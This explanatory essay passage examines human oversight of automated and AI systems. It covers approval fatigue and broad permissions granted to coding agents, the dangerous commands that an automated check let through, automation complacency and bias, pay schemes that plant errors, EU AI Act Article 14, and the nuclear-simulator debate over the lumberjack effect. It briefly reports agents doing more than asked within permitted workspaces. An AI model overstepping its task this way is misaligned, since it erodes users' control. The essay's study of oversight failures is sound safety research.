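Nobody has yet shown that this design works. Conklin and colleagues present their central claim, that such data can predict when people will review alerts badly, as a hypothesis to test. They also warn that technicians might start approving whatever the system still shows them, so they would require the system to present some routine cases for review and keep every hidden alert for later audit. An attack may also produce a slow series of minor alerts across several parts of the network. If the system hides each one because the technician is busy, nobody will see the pattern until the audit.

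### Asking people to check less

One person can't properly check everything that several fast systems do, so designers have to choose what to leave unchecked. The simplest choice is to review a random sample. This works well for estimating how often a system fails, and it suits what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which people monitor results across many tasks and then redesign or retrain the system. But it is a poor way to stop a particular mistake. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, a reviewer who checks a random 5 per cent has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing any of the 10, and the damage may already be done by then.

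Permissions set in advance let people decide while they have time to think. A user might let an agent edit one folder but not send anything over the internet. However, people tired of approval prompts often set permissions too broadly. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had allowed it to run any command, and another 43 per cent had rules that were nearly as permissive. Narrow permissions limit where an agent can act, but it can still do the wrong job there. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* had agents that did more than asked while staying within the permitted workspace.

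Approving a whole plan instead of each step also moves the decision earlier. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of plans but 3 per cent of individual permission requests, so they may read plans more carefully. They probably rejected some plans as a matter of taste, though, rather than because they saw a danger. Approving a plan also doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it.

Slowing down irreversible steps, such as deleting a database or sending a payment, gives the supervisor more time to check the actions where mistakes matter most. The delay helps only if the supervisor uses it. If the system goes ahead unless someone objects, an inattentive supervisor approves everything, so it is safer to make irreversible steps wait for explicit approval. American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles in the Iraq war had about 15 seconds to veto the system's decisions, with confusing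 displays and too little training, and Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. A longer window would have given the crews more time to check but would not have corrected the displays. The designer also has to know which steps are irreversible. Publishing a file looks easy to reverse, but nobody can recall the copies that other people have made.

Escalation by risk sends only the most dangerous cases to a person. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates this with an assumed rate of fatigue and concludes that fewer prompts help only if the important ones remain. The approach therefore depends on how well the system recognises danger. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in its experiment and let 116 through. The human testers had blocked 6 of those 116, so adding human review of every command would have raised the share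 blocked to only 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its automated check also goes back to asking the user for approval if it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A user who has left the agent alone for hours must then judge the agent's next command without having followed the work that led to it.

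## Why people stop checking reliable automation

A person supervising a single system, with time to spare and full authority to step in, can still miss its failure because it has worked so well for so long. After a year without a fault, watching the system can feel pointless in a way it would not if the system failed every day.

### Complacency and automation bias

Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) explain in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that most definitions of automation complacency involve a person who monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performs worse as a result. Automation bias means following a bad automated recommendation despite contrary evidence (an error of commission), or failing to act despite such evidence because no alarm sounded (an error of omission).

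Suppose a hospital computer recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, and the patient's chart would reveal the mistake. A nurse who approves the dose without opening the chart shows both complacency and automation bias. A nurse who reads the chart, sees that the dose looks wrong and approves it anyway shows automation bias but has checked properly. A pilot who stops watching an autopilot may be complacent even though the autopilot recommends nothing.

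The difference affects the remedy, because making people look at the chart helps only the first nurse. But Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that both problems depend on how people divide their attention.

Some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. In the *Do as AI say* experiments, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether the researchers labelled it as coming from an AI or a human colleague.

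### How checking declines

Imagine a radiologist who reviews an AI system's readings of medical scans, where one reading in 1,000 is wrong. At first the radiologist studies every scan and almost always agrees with the AI. On a busy afternoon they skip a few, and nothing bad happens. Soon they are skipping half. After 200 scans at that rate, there is only about a 10 per cent chance that they have left a wrong reading unchecked, so they will probably conclude that skipping is safe and do more of it. Eventually they miss an error, and they may not find out until the patient comes back months later.

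At each stage the radiologist saves time immediately and sees no penalty. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a similar process in operators of extremely reliable systems. They feel unneeded, put less effort into monitoring and underestimate the chance of a failure. Some of these systems fail about once in 10 million hours, or roughly 5,000 years of full-time work for one person.

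A visible failure can break this cycle, but sometimes it leaves people trusting the system too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in 10 of them. It also found that some clinicians dismissed alerts or trusted the AI too little, and that trust sometimes collapsed after an error even though the system was performing as well as expected.

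### The 1993 experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simple simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They had to manage the fuel and do a tracking task by hand, and the tracking needed constant small corrections. An automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, but it missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

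The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of the automation's failures than people with changing reliability. Gouraud and colleagues report that participants detected more than 70 per cent of malfunctions when they monitored by hand.

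For some of the people whose automation had constant reliability, that reliability was low, so complacency seems to depend on predictability as well as on good performance. Merritt and colleagues cite another experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still did worse than people who monitored by hand.

When monitoring was the participants' only job, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. They could evidently see the failures, so the participants with three jobs must have been giving their attention to the tracking and fuel tasks. That can be sensible if the automation handles most malfunctions and the tracking task goes wrong within seconds of being neglected.

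The participants were not pilots, and they saw several failures in half an hour, whereas an airline pilot may go years without one. The single-task result may be especially hard to extend to real work, because watching for frequent failures for half an hour is much less dull than monitoring a system through a night shift when nothing fails.

### Looking without noticing

Eye-tracking studies support the idea that complacent people look elsewhere. In work that Merritt and colleagues review, operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. But people can also look at a display while thinking about something else, and complacency persisted when two groups of researchers moved that display to the centre of the screen.

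Gouraud and colleagues suggest that mind wandering, meaning thoughts unrelated to the task, partly explains why people stop checking reliable automation. In studies they cite, people's minds wandered between 24 and 60 per cent of the time. In one, pilots flew a simulated landing approach and reported their thoughts when asked. With more automation and nothing to do, they were more likely to think about unrelated matters than to plan the rest of the flight. Nobody has established whether complacency frees attention for other thoughts or wandering thoughts make people complacent.

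Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, asked 12 volunteers to watch a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes and judge whether the autopilot's actions followed a rule. Participants waited between 8 and 92 seconds for each action. After longer waits, they responded more slowly and had looked around the display less in the seconds beforehand. The size of the effect is uncertain because only 12 people took part.

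Experts also miss errors in material they are looking at directly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7 per cent to 19.8 per cent.

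### Practice and instructions

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. Training that includes failures is more effective. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated process plant with an automated aid. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though not always thoroughly enough.

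Asking people to think about their trust in a system may not help. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians who completed a step meant to match their trust to the AI's reliability diagnosed no more accurately than physicians who did not. They overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30 per cent. Nothing in the study warned them when they trusted it too much, so they had little basis for correcting their estimates.

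### Why rare failures are hard to catch

People learn very little about rare failures from experience. If a system gets one answer in 1,000 wrong, someone who checks 100 answers has a 90 per cent chance of finding no errors, in which case they cannot distinguish the system from a perfect one.

When errors are rare, people's doubts are also less likely to be right. Suppose a reviewer is suspicious of 90 per cent of wrong answers and only 5 per cent of right ones, which is good judgement by most standards. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, fewer than 2 in 100 of the reviewer's suspicions will be justified. A reasonable reviewer learns to suppress these suspicions, including the justified ones.

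People also detect rare signals less reliably than common ones, even when both are equally clear. Gouraud and colleagues cite an attention experiment that found a strong positive correlation between how often a signal appeared and how often people detected it. A supervisor will therefore probably catch a smaller share of a system's failures as the system becomes more reliable. Greater reliability can still reduce the number of errors that get through. If errors fall from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent and the supervisor goes from catching 80 per cent of them to catching none, uncaught errors still fall from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, entirely because the system makes fewer errors.

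### The rising price of vigilance

Bastani and Cachon (2025) argue that paying people to keep checking an AI's work becomes more expensive as the AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives a more general version.

In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p. A worker chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1 and catches a share q(e) of the AI's errors, so the final answer is correct with probability

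1 − p(1 − q(e))

The employer can see whether answers are correct but not how much effort the worker makes. In a simple case, q(e) = e, effort costs the worker e²/2, and the employer pays R for each correct answer. A small increase in effort then raises the worker's expected pay by Rp per unit of effort and costs e per unit, so the worker stops when e = Rp. To get effort e, the employer has to pay R = e/p.

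| AI error rate | Pay per correct answer needed for half effort |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 |
| 1% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 500 |

Half effort costs the worker only 0.125 in the same units. The pay has to be enormous because a worker who submits the AI's answer unread is still right 99.9 per cent of the time and collects nearly all of it. Yin and colleagues prove that under any pay scheme based only on accuracy, the required pay rises without limit as errors become rarer, though it may rise more slowly than in the table.

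One proposed solution is to plant errors. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a small share of tasks, ρ, and pays the worker a bonus, b, for correcting each one. In the simple case, effort becomes e = ρb, which does not depend on the AI's own error rate. Planting errors in 5 per cent of tasks with a bonus of 10 produces half effort at an average cost of 0.25 per task. Airport X-ray machines already do something similar by adding images of fictional weapons to the scans of passengers' bags.

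Planted errors have to resemble real ones, or workers will learn to spot only the planted ones. Planting errors is also much safer in a batch of images awaiting labels than in a working power station, where someone would have to remove every error the operator missed. The model also assumes that workers care only about pay and effort. Pilots have their own lives at stake, and many doctors would check carefully without a bonus, so the figures overstate the cost of motivating them. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, argues that professional norms alone are not enough to sustain attention. That seems plausible given how radiologists and pilots behave, but the model can't establish it.

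Wharton also describes how organisations might respond. They could rationally choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged, or let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures. A more attractive option is an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so people know which tasks to check.

### The dispute over the concept

Some researchers think complacency explains less than it appears to. An investigator infers that an operator who missed a failure was complacent, then gives complacency as the reason for the miss. Moray and Inagaki, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, objected in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals.

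Even an ideal operator misses some warnings, because no one can watch ten gauges continuously. If the best schedule lets the operator check each gauge once every 10 minutes, the operator will miss 70 per cent of the warnings that last only 3 minutes.

In 2004, Dekker and Hollnagel made a broader criticism. They called complacency a folk model, an everyday label that replaces one description with another and is too vague for any observation to refute. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 by defending the related ideas of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, arguing that researchers can measure them separately from performance.

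Complacency is sometimes a circular explanation, inferred from the same missed failure it is meant to explain. Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis of American aviation incident reports in which 77 per cent of the incidents with suspected over-reliance on automation involved a probable failure of vigilance. If analysts suspected over-reliance because the crew had missed something, the way they defined it partly accounts for the high figure. The 1993 experiment is less open to this problem because the researchers varied the automation's reliability and compared groups. It shows that constant reliability causes people to miss more failures, but not that they checked less than they should have.

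### A standard for sufficient checking

To show that someone checked too little, an investigator needs a standard that doesn't depend on whether a failure followed. A simple one balances the cost of looking against the cost of finding a fault late. Let each check cost c in attention taken from other work, let faults occur at an average rate λ, and let an undetected fault do damage h per minute. With a check every τ minutes, a fault goes unnoticed for τ/2 minutes on average, so the total cost per minute is

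c/τ + λhτ/2

which is lowest when

τ = √(2c / (λh))

Suppose a check costs $1, an undetected fault does $20 of damage a minute, and faults occur every 1,000 minutes on average. The operator should then check every 10 minutes. If faults become 100 times rarer, the best interval rises to 100 minutes, and checking every 10 minutes wastes effort. An operator who checks a more reliable system less often may therefore be right, and is complacent only if the interval is longer than the best one.

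To apply this to a real case, an investigator needs estimates of all three quantities, based only on what the operator could have known at the time. The investigator also needs a record of what the operator looked at before the failure, from eye-tracking or a log of the screens they opened. Ideally, the investigator would have the same record for operators who had no failure. If those operators checked just as rarely, the checking rate alone can't explain the accident. A record that an operator looked at something also doesn't prove that they noticed what it showed.

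Few studies come close. The experiment by Bahner and colleagues measured how much of the information needed to verify the aid's advice people opened, a standard that doesn't depend on whether the aid failed. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a multi-task flight simulation and applies it to earlier data. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the model prescribes, which supports the idea of complacency. But the best strategy in that model is the same however reliable the automation is, while in the formula above it changes with reliability. The validity of a complacency finding therefore depends on the assumptions about costs behind it.

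Questionnaires are easier to use but less convincing, because people under a heavy workload may not do what they say they would. Merritt and colleagues surveyed 475 people online and found that attitudes to monitoring predicted how often people said they would check automation in hypothetical situations (a correlation with a magnitude of 0.42).

### Physicians and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether physicians would notice an AI system breaking down. Their study, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, appeared in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but its accuracy was 90 per cent in the first block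 of ten recordings, 60 per cent in the second, 50 per cent in the third and zero in the last. In the last block, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue to the malfunction.

The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to see the AI's answer first. The other half had to classify the sound and rate their confidence before seeing the AI's answer. They could then change their minds. Psychologists call this kind of design cognitive forcing.

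Participants' average accuracy with the AI fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. They would have scored 90 per cent in the first block by accepting every answer, but they sometimes overrode the AI when it was right. In the three later blocks they were more accurate than the AI, so they must have overridden some of its errors, but they were less accurate than people who judged the same sounds unaided.

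In the last block, there were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong, so every correct answer was an override. Participants overrode the AI in 58 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer showed no sign of helping. In the last block, participants who judged first got 52 per cent of their final answers correct, against 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The gap is less than two standard errors, so it is only weak evidence that forcing people to judge first does harm. The first group's unaided judgements stayed about as accurate throughout, so fatigue or harder recordings are unlikely to explain the decline in their final answers. These participants sometimes gave up a correct answer after seeing a different one from the AI.

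This may be because the participants' confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent accuracy led people to question themselves rather than the system. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned declining reliability unprompted, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked whether the system had changed.

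Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, and none could examine a patient or consult other results. The AI also deteriorated much faster than most real systems would. A slower decline would probably be harder to notice, although a doctor with a patient in the room would have more evidence of it.

### When judging first does help

Other experiments have reduced over-reliance by making people think. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people make decisions about food with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to accept wrong advice than showing them the advice with an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. In 2025 De Jong and colleagues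 reported reducing over-reliance by giving people only part of the AI's explanation and leaving them to work out the rest.

The experiments differ in too many ways to show why the results conflict. One plausible reason is that the food advice came with explanations, which people could compare with their own reasoning. The physicians were given only the word "normal" or "abnormal", so when they disagreed with the system they couldn't tell which of them was wrong. Requiring people to make a first judgement ensures that they have looked, but it can't make them trust what they saw over a system they believe is right 96 per cent of the time.

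Schlicker and colleagues suggest giving physicians better cues, such as the AI's uncertainty, and sharing the job of detecting malfunctions with hospitals and developers, who can track results across many patients. They also propose two definitions of successful oversight: the human and AI together do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the human alone. By the second definition, oversight failed in three of the four blocks.

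### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the article generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

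The evidence suggests that awareness of automation bias does little by itself. Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions do not prevent the bias and that it affects teams as well as individuals, so a second reviewer may accept the same wrong match. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could measure that share by planting errors, as Anthropic did when it inserted dangerous commands into testers' sessions.

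The requirements are law but do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and policing. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI safety components in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the late arrival of technical standards meant to help providers comply.

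## Whether more automation makes takeover harder

An operator who checks an automated process carefully can still struggle to take it over, because people learn less about a process by watching it than by running it. Researchers call this being out of the loop. If this explanation is right, takeover should get harder as the machine does more of the work. Experiments with students mostly support this prediction, but simulator studies of nuclear operators mostly do not.

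### How an operator falls out of the loop

*A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems* (Andersson, 2010) studied operators at Swedish nuclear plants whose control system could start a turbine in manual, step or automatic mode. Suppose a steam valve on the turbine has begun to stick. An operator starting the turbine by hand opens the valve, sees a weaker response than usual and learns that something is wrong. An automatic program might command the valve to open further, so the turbine would speed up normally and the operator would get no sign of the fault.

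Even when the screen shows everything, a person who only watches processes the information more passively than one who operates the system. Psychologists have found that people remember material better if they produced it themselves than if they read it (the generation effect). An operator who chose each valve position will probably remember the sequence better than one who watched it scroll past.

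The operator's understanding of the plant then goes out of date, because the plant has changed since they last looked closely. If the program suddenly stops, they have to work out what it had been doing, what state it left the plant in and which odd reading indicates the actual fault. This adds to the time they need to take over, while the time available is already running out.

In 1985, one engine of a Boeing 747 lost thrust on China Airlines flight 006, and the autopilot countered the imbalance. The aircraft was already rolling when the captain switched the autopilot off, and it fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. NASA lecture slides use the flight as an example of a crew failing to monitor engine thrust, and divide the out-of-the-loop problem into failures to notice, failures to understand and loss of skill.

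### The 1995 navigation experiment

Endsley and Kiris tested whether more automation makes takeover harder in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Students made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. The help ranged from none to full automation, and at the levels in between, the students kept some say in the decision. Then the expert system failed, and the students had to decide alone.

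Students who had worked with more automation took longer to decide after it failed, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. The loss of awareness was smaller when students kept some control. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. The study's design partly supports this conclusion, because the students had only one task and so can't have lost track by attending to another.

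Later results were less clear. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber varied the level of automation in a dynamic control task. Situation awareness tended to be higher with more automation, but it had almost no relation to performance after a failure.

Automation may raise or lower awareness because it frees attention, which people can give to the process or to something else. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a research review, found that drivers in automated cars who were busy with something unrelated to driving were less aware than manual drivers. It is less clear how often partial automation leads drivers to look away. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road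 and others did not.

### The lumberjack effect

The lumberjack effect is the hypothesis that more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. The name comes from a saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of a system that helps surgeons find their way during an operation in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). A highly automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but if it makes an error, it should leave them worse off than a less automated version would.

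Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the hypothesis in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each one and measured how well the rankings agreed. They used Kendall's tau, which is +1 if every increase in automation goes with an increase in the other measure, −1 if every increase goes with a decrease, and 0 if there is no consistent trend.

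| Measure | Experiments | Average tau as automation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The gain in routine performance is the firmest result. Of the nine experiments that measured performance after a breakdown, five found that it worsened with more automation and three found no relation. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Tau uses only the order of the conditions, so it measures how consistent the losses were but not how large, and a delay of half a second would count the same as one of ten minutes.

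The losses were concentrated where automation goes from analysing information to selecting an action. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of the process, so a system that diagnoses a fault does less harm than one that also picks the remedy.

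That −0.90 rests on very little evidence, though. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and both came from the same research group in Berlin. The boundary is a plausible place for the losses to begin, but the evidence for it is weaker than the number makes it look.

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI meant to support a decision often replaces the person's own analysis, which turns the person into a passive supervisor.

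Even if the lumberjack effect is real, it isn't always a reason to automate less. Suppose that extra automation reduces losses by 1 unit on each shift when it works and adds 500 units on each shift when it fails. It is worth having if it fails on fewer than about one shift in 500. A designer needs to know the size of the loss to make this calculation, and can't get it from the meta-analysis.

### The evidence from Halden

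Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the results applied to skilled operators of complex plants. In 2018 they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Just one of those four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and it found no significant effect of automation. The difference was in the predicted direction, but could easily have been due to chance.

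The Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme based in Norway, had better evidence from years of studying people and automation in realistic nuclear simulators. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning describe their reanalysis of four of the project's studies.

In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50 per cent power and did the basic monitoring. The operators, who had never worked with automation that ran a whole plant, stepped in when something failed. The researchers used measures of awareness and performance, video, simulator logs and interviews to find moments when operators had fallen out of the loop. A process expert also pressed a button during each session whenever the crew seemed to lose track. The researchers classified 17 events as probably out of the loop and 127 as in the loop.

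Specialists then reviewed the 17 events, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected losses in performance did not occur. This is strong evidence that operators don't inevitably lose track of what is happening when automation runs the plant. The study varied the displays, staffing and difficulty but didn't compare the plant with a less automated one, so it provides weaker evidence about the effect of *more* automation.

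The second reanalysis, of a 1998 study, raised doubts about whether anyone can measure the degree of automation in a real plant. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce this classification from the simulator's records, counting how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how often operators had taken over from them manually. None of their formulas matched the experts' classification, and by choosing among formulas they could justify almost any other classification.

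Several airlines had run into the same difficulty, according to an FAA report. They had written policies around fixed levels of automation, then dropped them because pilots combine the autopilot, autothrottle and other features in ways that can't be ranked from less to more automated. If nobody can say which of two situations is more automated, the lumberjack effect can't be used to predict which would make takeover harder, though an operator could still fall out of the loop in either.

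The other two studies were controlled experiments on computerised procedures, which guide operators through a task and can carry out some of the steps. In the first, at a French simulator in 2002, more automation made routine work more efficient and had no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. But the participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they didn't have to use the system. The reported statistics suggest there were only about six of them.

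The second experiment, which Jamieson and Skraaning published as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), was much more realistic. Eight crews of licensed operators worked in a full-scope simulator, following procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. They spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to stop the leak by closing a second valve, called a block valve. A new disturbance and then a reactor trip each set off the relief system again, so the stuck valve kept causing problems.

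More automation did not significantly change how quickly or how well the crews dealt with the failure, or how heavy they found the workload. Situation awareness rose with automation, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

### How well the objections hold up

In their 2020 reply, Wickens and colleagues welcomed a test with real operators but made five objections to the second experiment.

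The critics argued that the experiment tested the wrong failure, because a valve in the plant had failed while the computerised procedures went on working. An aid designed to help crews manage faults might well help them with this one. They said a proper test would make the aid itself disappear or recommend a wrong step. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve did stop the automation, which couldn't continue until the conditions for its next step were met. Endsley, who otherwise sided with the critics, agreed that this was a realistic failure. The objection therefore narrows the result but doesn't overturn it. The experiment shows how crews cope when a plant fault halts the automation, but not how they would cope with an aid that gives bad advice.

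The criticism of the awareness measure is stronger. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of eight plant readings, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Someone who worked out the problem late could also score well, because the questions came at the end. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that no awareness measure has been adequately validated for process control, and that the 2014 meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect measures. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the crews knew the state of the plant when they needed to. The reported rise in awareness doesn't support the lumberjack effect, but it is too uncertain to count as evidence against it.

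In their own ratings, the operators did report more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation, and the trend was statistically reliable. Jamieson and Skraaning thought this might reflect unfamiliarity with the new system or a dislike of it. Wickens and colleagues objected that the pair were discounting evidence that didn't suit them. The ratings deserve some weight, since experienced operators may sense that they would struggle in a harder emergency. But people can feel less in control than they are, and these crews performed about equally well whatever they felt.

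Eight crews are also too few to rule out a modest loss. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences measured for each crew. The awareness scores and ratings came from roughly 22 individual operators, which may partly explain why those measures showed effects and crew performance did not.

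Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that their sample may have been too small to detect effects on performance. They then added two more scenarios from the same series of experiments, which by their calculation gave them a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect. They again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This addresses much of the concern, but the 94 per cent figure assumes an effect of a certain size, so they could still have missed a smaller loss.

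Finally, Wickens and colleagues are right that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test whether crews trade better routine work for worse work in a failure. This matters little, because the disputed half of the hypothesis is that crews with more automation cope worse when something fails, and the experiment compared how crews coped with a failure under four conditions.

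In 2024, Endsley also objected that every scenario involved a stuck valve, so crews were unlikely to be surprised after their first one. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that crews still differed widely in how soon they used the block valve, and that some never solved the problem. This shows that the task stayed difficult, but crews may still have expected the failure. Surprise roughly doubled airline pilots' response times in a simulated stall, so a test without it may miss much of the harm from being out of the loop.

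In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion that designers of complex systems shouldn't rely on the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues consider the question open. The nuclear results justify Jamieson and Skraaning's warning, because no good experiment shows a large loss among trained crews, but they don't justify assuming that the loss is zero. Results from other skilled workers are mixed. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe tested experts in a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation and reports that the experiment confirmed some of the laboratory findings.

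### What counts as an automation failure

The disagreement about the stuck valve grew into a wider one. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly to test predictions about it. They proposed three main kinds:

- Elementary failures, in which the automation itself breaks, for instance through a programming error or a loss of power.
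- Systemic failures, in which the automation works as designed but something around it goes wrong, such as a sensor that feeds it false readings.
- Breakdowns in interaction, in which the design misleads people, for instance by hiding which mode the automation is in.

The 737 MAX crashes show why the definition of automation failure matters. MCAS followed its programming when it pushed the nose down, so on a narrow definition the automation never failed, though for the pilots it plainly had. A systemic failure like this may also be harder to take over from than a simple breakdown, because the system keeps running as if nothing were wrong and no signal tells a person to step in.

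Most experiments don't test this. In one of 15 commentaries on the proposal, Kanaan and Donmez classified the failures used in published experiments on automated driving and found only two studies with systemic failures. In a typical study, the automation hands over control or stops working, and researchers measure how quickly the driver responds.

The commentators disagreed about what to do next. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to study how whole systems of people and machines respond to failures. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, warned that the concept becomes less useful as the boundaries of the system expand. van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, offered a complementary classification. Randall Mumaw made the most practical suggestion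 in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), arguing that human-factors specialists should concentrate on how well the interface shows what the automation is doing, whether or not it has failed.

Endsley accepted the proposed categories as a reasonable list of things that go wrong, but noted that nobody had shown that people respond differently to each. Skraaning and Jamieson agreed that this needed testing and said they had begun simulator experiments on systemic failures.

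Endsley also argued that accidents had already settled the larger question. In a published list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, 58 per cent involved pilots who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. In Endsley's view, automation makes such events more likely but not certain, so a few experiments that find no effect don't disprove the link.

The accidents show that professionals fall out of the loop too, not just students in laboratories. But they can't show that more automation makes takeover worse, because the list includes only flights on which something went wrong and doesn't compare them with less automated flights. If automation makes poor takeovers much more likely, large enough experiments with professional crews should find worse performance on average.

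### Automation that shows what it is doing

If operators fall out of the loop partly because they can't see what the automation is doing, showing them should help. Researchers call this automation transparency. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that tested it with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator.

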